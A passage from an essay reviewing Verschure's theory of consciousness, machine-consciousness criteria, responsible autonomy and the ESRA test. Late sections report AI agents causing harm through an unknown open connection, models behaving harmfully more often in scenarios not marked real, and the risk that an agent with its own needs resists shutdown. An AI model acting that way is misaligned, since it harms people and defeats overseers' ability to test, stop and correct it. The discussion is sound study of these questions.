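In 2016 Verschure mapped his theory onto the brainstem, the midbrain, the loops between thalamus and cortex, and the connections between areas of the cortex. The thalamus is a relay deep in the brain through which most sensory signals reach the cortex. In his later, more detailed account, the brainstem and the hypothalamus handle bodily needs and basic behaviours such as flight. A pathway from the midbrain through the thalamus to the cortex releases movements the brain has already prepared. The cerebellum supplies well-timed learned responses, and a network that includes the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction supports inferences about what others are thinking.

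Disorders of consciousness fit the layered part of this account. Damage to the upper brainstem can put someone in a coma. Widespread damage to the cortex or thalamus can leave a patient in a vegetative state, with reflexes and a cycle of sleeping and waking but no sign of awareness. Mathews and colleagues cite a 2011 study of such patients by Mélanie Boly and colleagues. Boly's group played them series of tones with an occasional odd one and used electrical recordings to estimate how brain areas influenced one another. Signals travelling up from the sensory areas looked normal, but signals from the frontal cortex back down to the temporal cortex were impaired.

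Verschure's theory requires signals in that direction, because consciousness has to send norms back to unconscious control. But global workspace theory also requires them, for broadcasting, so the finding doesn't favour his theory over its rivals. Evidence from the cerebellum doesn't either. The cerebellum contains about 70% of the neurons in the central nervous system, yet people with severe damage to it are clumsy but conscious. Verschure can explain this by saying that the cerebellum works in real time and therefore outside awareness, but Tononi and Koch can explain it by saying that its parts work too independently to form a whole.

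Children born with almost no cortex are a harder case for the theory. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that some of them are conscious, since they smile, cry and respond to familiar people, and that the upper brainstem must therefore be enough for a basic form of experience. Verschure's distinction between primary and secondary consciousness might be compatible with this. However, he gives both forms the same function, dealing with hidden states. If Merker is right, Verschure has to show that a brain with almost no cortex can deal with hidden states too.

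Verschure complained that anatomy constrains global workspace theory too little, but anatomy also constrains his own mapping only loosely. In 2026, he mapped the capacities behind volition to brain circuits and called each assignment a hypothesis about where an operation could take place. *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, the companion paper, proposes interventions that could refute these assignments.

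Verschure cites work that links the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to choosing an action, and the angular gyrus and temporoparietal junction to comparing the outcome with the intention afterwards. He takes this as support for late evaluation. The temporoparietal junction also helps people work out what others are thinking, as one might expect if a single system evolved for both jobs, although the region is large and has many functions.

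Evidence from dementia counts against Verschure's social claim. People with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia break social norms and misread others' feelings while remaining awake and aware of their surroundings. Verschure could reply that the disease damages the use of norms but spares the memory that produces them. His claim would gain real support from patients who lost the ability to infer intentions and the unity of experience together. Vegetative patients can't provide that support, because they lose nearly every other ability at the same time.

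Only the infant studies bear directly on the social claim. They support its premise that minds infer intentions early in life, but they don't test whether consciousness is involved. The rat-like robot and Ada support layered control. The students' eye movements support a separation between fast control and later awareness, and they would support it equally well if consciousness had evolved in an animal that had no contact with others.

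## What a conscious machine would need, and how researchers have responded

Experiments on people and infants have not shown what consciousness is for. A machine might show this, because its builders could add or remove each component the theory describes and see what changes. Verschure's account specifies most of what such a machine would need. The table compares this specification with the robot that foraged for lamps.

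| What the machine needs | Stated or inferred | The foraging robot |
|---|---|---|
| A body, physical or virtual, with needs of its own | Stated | Has one |
| Fast unconscious control through reflexes and learned responses | Stated | Has it |
| A built-in assumption that agents with intentions cause new events | Stated | Lacks it |
| Parallel simulations of what others want and what it could do itself | Stated | Lacks them |
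| A memory that turns the simulations into one sequence with a self in it | Stated | Stores only what happened |
| Norms drawn from that sequence and fed back to fast control as value | Stated | Lacks them |
| A life among agents whose intentions affect it | Inferred | Forages alone |
| One body that can do only one thing at a time | Inferred | Has one |
| Fast control that keeps learning | Inferred | Has it |

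The machine has to live among other agents because it must learn norms from its own experience. If a programmer wrote in a rule against taking another robot's lamp, the rule would not come from anything the machine had experienced, and the machine would have had no credit or blame to assign.

The single body matters because a machine with only one can't try most of the actions it simulates. A program running as a thousand copies could send half of them forward and half back and pool the results, so it would have less need for a memory that puts everything into one sequence. And if engineers froze the machine's fast control after training, later evaluation could not correct it.

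Verschure does not list language or human-level intelligence as requirements, because he dates consciousness to the animals of the Cambrian. The machine's builders would want a complete log for quale parsing, but the machine could be conscious without one. Building a machine with everything in the table would still not answer Velmans's question of why these functions should come with experience.

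### Placing machines in a morphospace

In comparative anatomy, researchers use a morphospace to plot body forms along a few traits and see which regions real animals occupy and which stay empty. Arsiwalla and colleagues applied the idea to consciousness in 2017 and revised their version in 2023.

Arsiwalla and colleagues began with two scales that doctors use for patients with brain damage, wakefulness and awareness. Wakefulness reflects the processes that keep the organism alive, and doctors can measure it by how much glucose the brain consumes. Awareness covers perceiving, predicting and acting on purpose. The two normally rise and fall together, but in the vegetative state only wakefulness remains. To apply the scales to machines, the researchers generalised wakefulness into autonomous complexity and awareness into computational complexity. They then added social complexity, because they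 think consciousness helps organisms compete and cooperate.

The space includes bacteria, bees, primates and people alongside deep neural networks, social robots, Apple's assistant Siri and IBM's question-answering system Watson. Arsiwalla and colleagues describe their approach as qualitative, and placed each system by judging how it compares with the others. In their view, AlphaGo computes impressively but has nothing like wakefulness, while engineered cells have some of the properties of life and very little cognition. A conscious machine would have to combine cognition with lifelike properties and tie its problem-solving to its own survival.

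They were more generous about social complexity, comparing the way AlphaGo's successors learned, by playing against themselves, to training through social interaction. But the rules of Go fix each player's goal, so self-play lacks the hidden intentions that make "who" difficult in Verschure's theory.

The morphospace also allows for kinds of consciousness that nobody has observed. Besides biological consciousness, the 2017 version includes synthetic consciousness, group consciousness arising from interactions among individuals, and simulated consciousness in virtual agents that inhabit a simulated world. Simulated consciousness would be possible only if a body can be virtual, and Verschure and his critics disagree about whether it can.

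Arsiwalla and colleagues measure computational complexity with integrated information, the central quantity in Tononi's theory. They treat it as a general measure that they can apply to artificial systems, even though Tononi's theory implies that digital computers have almost none of it. The measure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Verschure's work. By 2026 he was arguing that a theory of experience that leaves out needs, body and action implies that almost any causal system is conscious.

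The philosopher Kathinka Evers and colleagues, including Verschure, took a different approach in 2025 by proposing a model of consciousness with several levels and dimensions, which researchers could define and try to reproduce one at a time. They used awareness as their example. With this model, researchers don't have to declare a machine simply conscious or not. The approach is harder to apply to DACtoc because its parts depend on one another. A machine with the norm-extracting part but no unified sequence would have nothing to extract norms from.

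### The six capacities of responsible autonomy

In November 2026 Verschure published two papers on free will that build on DACtoc. He argues that what people call free will is a set of control abilities that animals need to live among others whose intentions are hidden. He calls this set responsible autonomy and divides it into six capacities. He thinks an agent must have all six before others can fairly hold it accountable. He also checked current AI against each capacity.

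| Capacity | What the agent can do | Verschure's verdict on current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Step back from immediate events and simulate what is not present | Shallow, because training fixes the internal representations |
| Endogenous drive | Act from needs of its own | Absent, because people supply the objectives |
| Leeway | Generate alternatives from its own history and model of the world | Random sampling from data that people supplied |
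| Normative self-governance | Infer norms, weigh them against its needs and revise them | Conforms to norms that its trainers imposed |
| Diachronic integrity | Hold to a plan or promise despite distractions | A longer memory buffer without real commitment |
| Experiential ownership | Recognise actions as its own, including ones it only considered | No comparison of intention, action and outcome against a model of itself |

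He concludes that no current system is close to responsible autonomy, and that the people who design and deploy these systems are accountable for any harm the systems cause.

The capacities are criteria for responsible agency and would make poor criteria for consciousness. Verschure himself places psychopathy at the bottom of the scale for normative self-governance and anarchic hand at the bottom of the scale for ownership. Anarchic hand is a neurological condition in which a person's hand makes purposeful movements that the person disowns. People with either condition are conscious. In 2016 Verschure treated the hard problem as a problem of method. He now rejects the question of what it is like to be an agent, complaining that it gives experience "a veto over measurement", but he still proposes to study the experience of artificial agents through quale parsing.

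Some of Verschure's conclusions are stronger than his arguments support. By leeway, he has in mind the randomness in how a language model picks its next word, but a model can also write out several plans, compare them and choose one. He could answer that those plans still derive from human data instead of the model's own history. But people also get most of their options from other people, so he needs to say how much of an agent's history has to be its own.

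Verschure also draws on incidents of mid-2026 in which AI agents did harm through a live connection that their designers did not know was open. In related tests, models behaved harmfully in 31 to 82% of cases. The rates fell once the scenario was clearly marked as real, and malicious uploads stopped altogether. Verschure infers that the models had no norms of their own and were conforming to whatever frame their trainers had imposed. But models that did have norms could also behave differently when a situation is real, just as a person with norms might shoot strangers in a video game but would never do so in the street.

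As evidence about drive, he cites agents that faced an impossible task and judged their own usefulness to be "near zero", which he takes to show that they had nothing at stake. But he also warns against treating a model's written reasoning as evidence of what controls it. If the agents' judgement comes from such reasoning, he can't rely on it here.

### How the ESRA test would work

*The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems* proposes a way to replace such readings with measurements. In the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), the tester starts by assuming that a system has neither autonomy nor responsibility. The tester then disturbs a variable inside the system and predicts which other internal variable should change before the behaviour does. If the behaviour looks right but the predicted internal change never happens, the tester counts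 the behaviour as mimicry.

The clearest case is the gate through which a planned action must pass before the agent carries it out:

$$g=\mathbf{1}[b\ge\theta_f]\cdot\mathbf{1}[c\ge\theta_c]\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[|\hat{A}|\ge\theta_0+\eta_c\hat{C}\big]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the gate stays shut if any condition fails. The plan has to be coherent ($b$) and based on a model that has recently been reliable ($c$). The agent's net drive towards or away from the plan, $|\hat{A}|$, has to exceed a level that rises with the conflict between its drives, $\hat{C}$. The thresholds are $\theta_f$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_0$, and $\eta_c$ sets how steeply the required level rises with conflict.

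Suppose that $\theta_0$ is 0.3 and $\eta_c$ is 0.5. With a conflict of 0.2, the threshold for acting is 0.4, and the agent acts on a plan with a net drive of 0.5. If the conflict rises to 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.7 and the same plan fails, so the agent goes back to generating alternatives. A tester could raise the conflict by putting a robot's only lamp beside a hostile rival. The threshold should rise before the robot hesitates. A chatbot given the same dilemma might also write a hesitant answer, but possibly only because it learned from text written by hesitant people.

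Ownership has a similar internal measure. The agent counts an action as its own by default, and its sense of ownership shrinks only when errors are larger than it expects. Goal errors matter most while the goal is far away, and movement errors matter more as it gets close. The theory therefore predicts that people will still feel a movement is theirs when it differs from the one they made, as long as it served their intention. Evidence for this comes from stroke patients. Researchers enhanced the movements of the patients' weakened arms in the direction they intended. The patients attributed the movements fully to themselves and used the arm more, even after the enhancement stopped.

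Companies rarely let outsiders alter the internals of their models. ESRA therefore has a second mode, in which the tester changes the situation instead, for example by describing a dilemma, but the result is less certain. If the tester can't read the relevant variable at all, the verdict is "not identified", which is neither a pass nor a fail. When applied to the agents in the 2026 incidents, this mode showed deficits in drive, normative self-governance and ownership, and the other three capacities were not identified. The verdicts in the table above are firmer than these results. Three deficits would still be enough for Verschure's conclusion, since he holds that an agent needs all six capacities, but those three depend partly on disputed readings of the incidents.

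A score can be too high, because each capacity has an upper limit as well as a lower one. For example, addiction pushes one channel of drive above its upper limit, and psychosis can push leeway above its limit.

Nobody has yet built the architecture to Verschure's specification or run any system through the full test. His project ADA-Collab is meant to compare an AI agent that has needs and acquires norms with one that follows rules supplied from outside. He predicts that the rule-following agent will do as well on simple tasks but fail on drive, leeway and ownership, and fall further behind as the social situation becomes more complex. If it fails on none of the six capacities, or on all of them, he accepts that his theory of volition is wrong. DACtoc could still be right in that case, because an agent might lack responsible autonomy and still be conscious.

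Verschure acknowledges that the project also raises a safety problem. An agent with its own needs has a reason to resist being switched off, and it can sacrifice any norm it has learned to meet those needs. He therefore adds a separate test, ESRA-S, which checks that people can stop and inspect the machine and that it cannot change certain norms. He proposes that the deployer set the stop mechanism and those norms in advance, so a safe version of the machine would have some rules of the kind he criticises in current AI, alongside the norms it learned.

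### Reception among other researchers

Verschure co-wrote every development described so far, and Solé, who edited the 2016 theme issue, also co-wrote the morphospace paper. Most research programmes grow this way, but none of these papers is an independent judgement of the theory. Verschure counts more than 370 studies derived from DAC, including computer models, robots and clinical work. According to the companion paper, rehabilitation based on DAC helped stroke patients recover better than standard treatment did. That is a good reason to take the control theory seriously, but it isn't evidence that consciousness evolved for dealing with other agents, since a therapy could exploit the link between intention and movement whatever consciousness is for.

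In 2016 the neuroscientist Anil Seth led a group chapter on action and consciousness that discusses DAC alongside rival theories. The chapter introduced DAC to researchers with other theoretical views, but Verschure was again a co-author.

In 2022, Verschure joined a wider dispute about Tononi's integrated information theory. Bjorn Merker, Kenneth Williford and David Rudrauf had published a critique arguing that the theory mistakes a general property of efficient networks for consciousness. Verschure's commentary on their article made five recommendations for the field, drawn from his 2016 paper. Merker and his co-authors then replied to the commentators. The exchange let Verschure present his method but did not test his own theory, because it was about Tononi's.

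DACtoc is also missing from prominent comparisons of theories. Seth and the philosopher Tim Bayne did not include it among the 22 theories of consciousness they listed in a 2022 review. Liad Mudrik and colleagues (2025) brought together proponents of five theories: global neuronal workspace theory, integrated information theory, higher-order theories, recurrent processing theory and predictive processing. Neither group discussed DACtoc, even to reject it. One likely reason is that many laboratories can test the leading theories' competing predictions about brain activity, whereas testing Verschure's most distinctive proposal requires building a machine.

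### Whether a conscious machine would have to be alive

Seth has since become a leading critic of the idea that a computer could be conscious. In a 2025 article he argued that computation may not be enough for consciousness, which he thinks depends on our nature as living organisms, a position he calls biological naturalism. One reason is that a simulation need not have the properties of what it simulates. A simulated storm, for example, doesn't make anything wet. Another is that nobody can cleanly separate the brain's "software" from its living tissue. He also traces experience to the brain's regulation of the body, down to the metabolism of cells that constantly rebuild themselves. He concludes that AI is unlikely to be conscious on its current course, but that consciousness is more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

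Like biological naturalists, Verschure ties experience to a system that maintains itself and has something at stake, and he thinks current AI has no stake. But he thinks nothing rules out a conscious machine in advance. He objects that biological naturalists leave open what counts as alive, and so risk replacing the ghost in the machine with "a ghost in the flesh".

Researchers differ over how far down a conscious machine's self-maintenance has to go. Verschure points out that worms and primates both keep their cells running without controlling the process. He holds that the agent begins at the level of sensors, effectors and needs, and he treats whatever lies below as inherited equipment. The sensors and effectors can be purely informational, so a program running on a network could qualify, provided the deficit it works to reduce is its own.

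The condition that a machine have needs of its own is difficult to pin down. A programmer can write a variable called "energy" and make the program try to keep it high, but that doesn't mean the program needs energy. One test is to change the reading without meeting the need. If a robot with an almost empty battery stops looking for lamps as soon as someone sets its charge reading to full, it was only pursuing a number. Rats, however, can fail a similar test. In experiments from the 1960s, some rats that could press one lever for food and another to stimulate their own brains chose the stimulation until they starved. A criterion strict enough to exclude the robot could therefore also exclude an animal that certainly has needs of its own.
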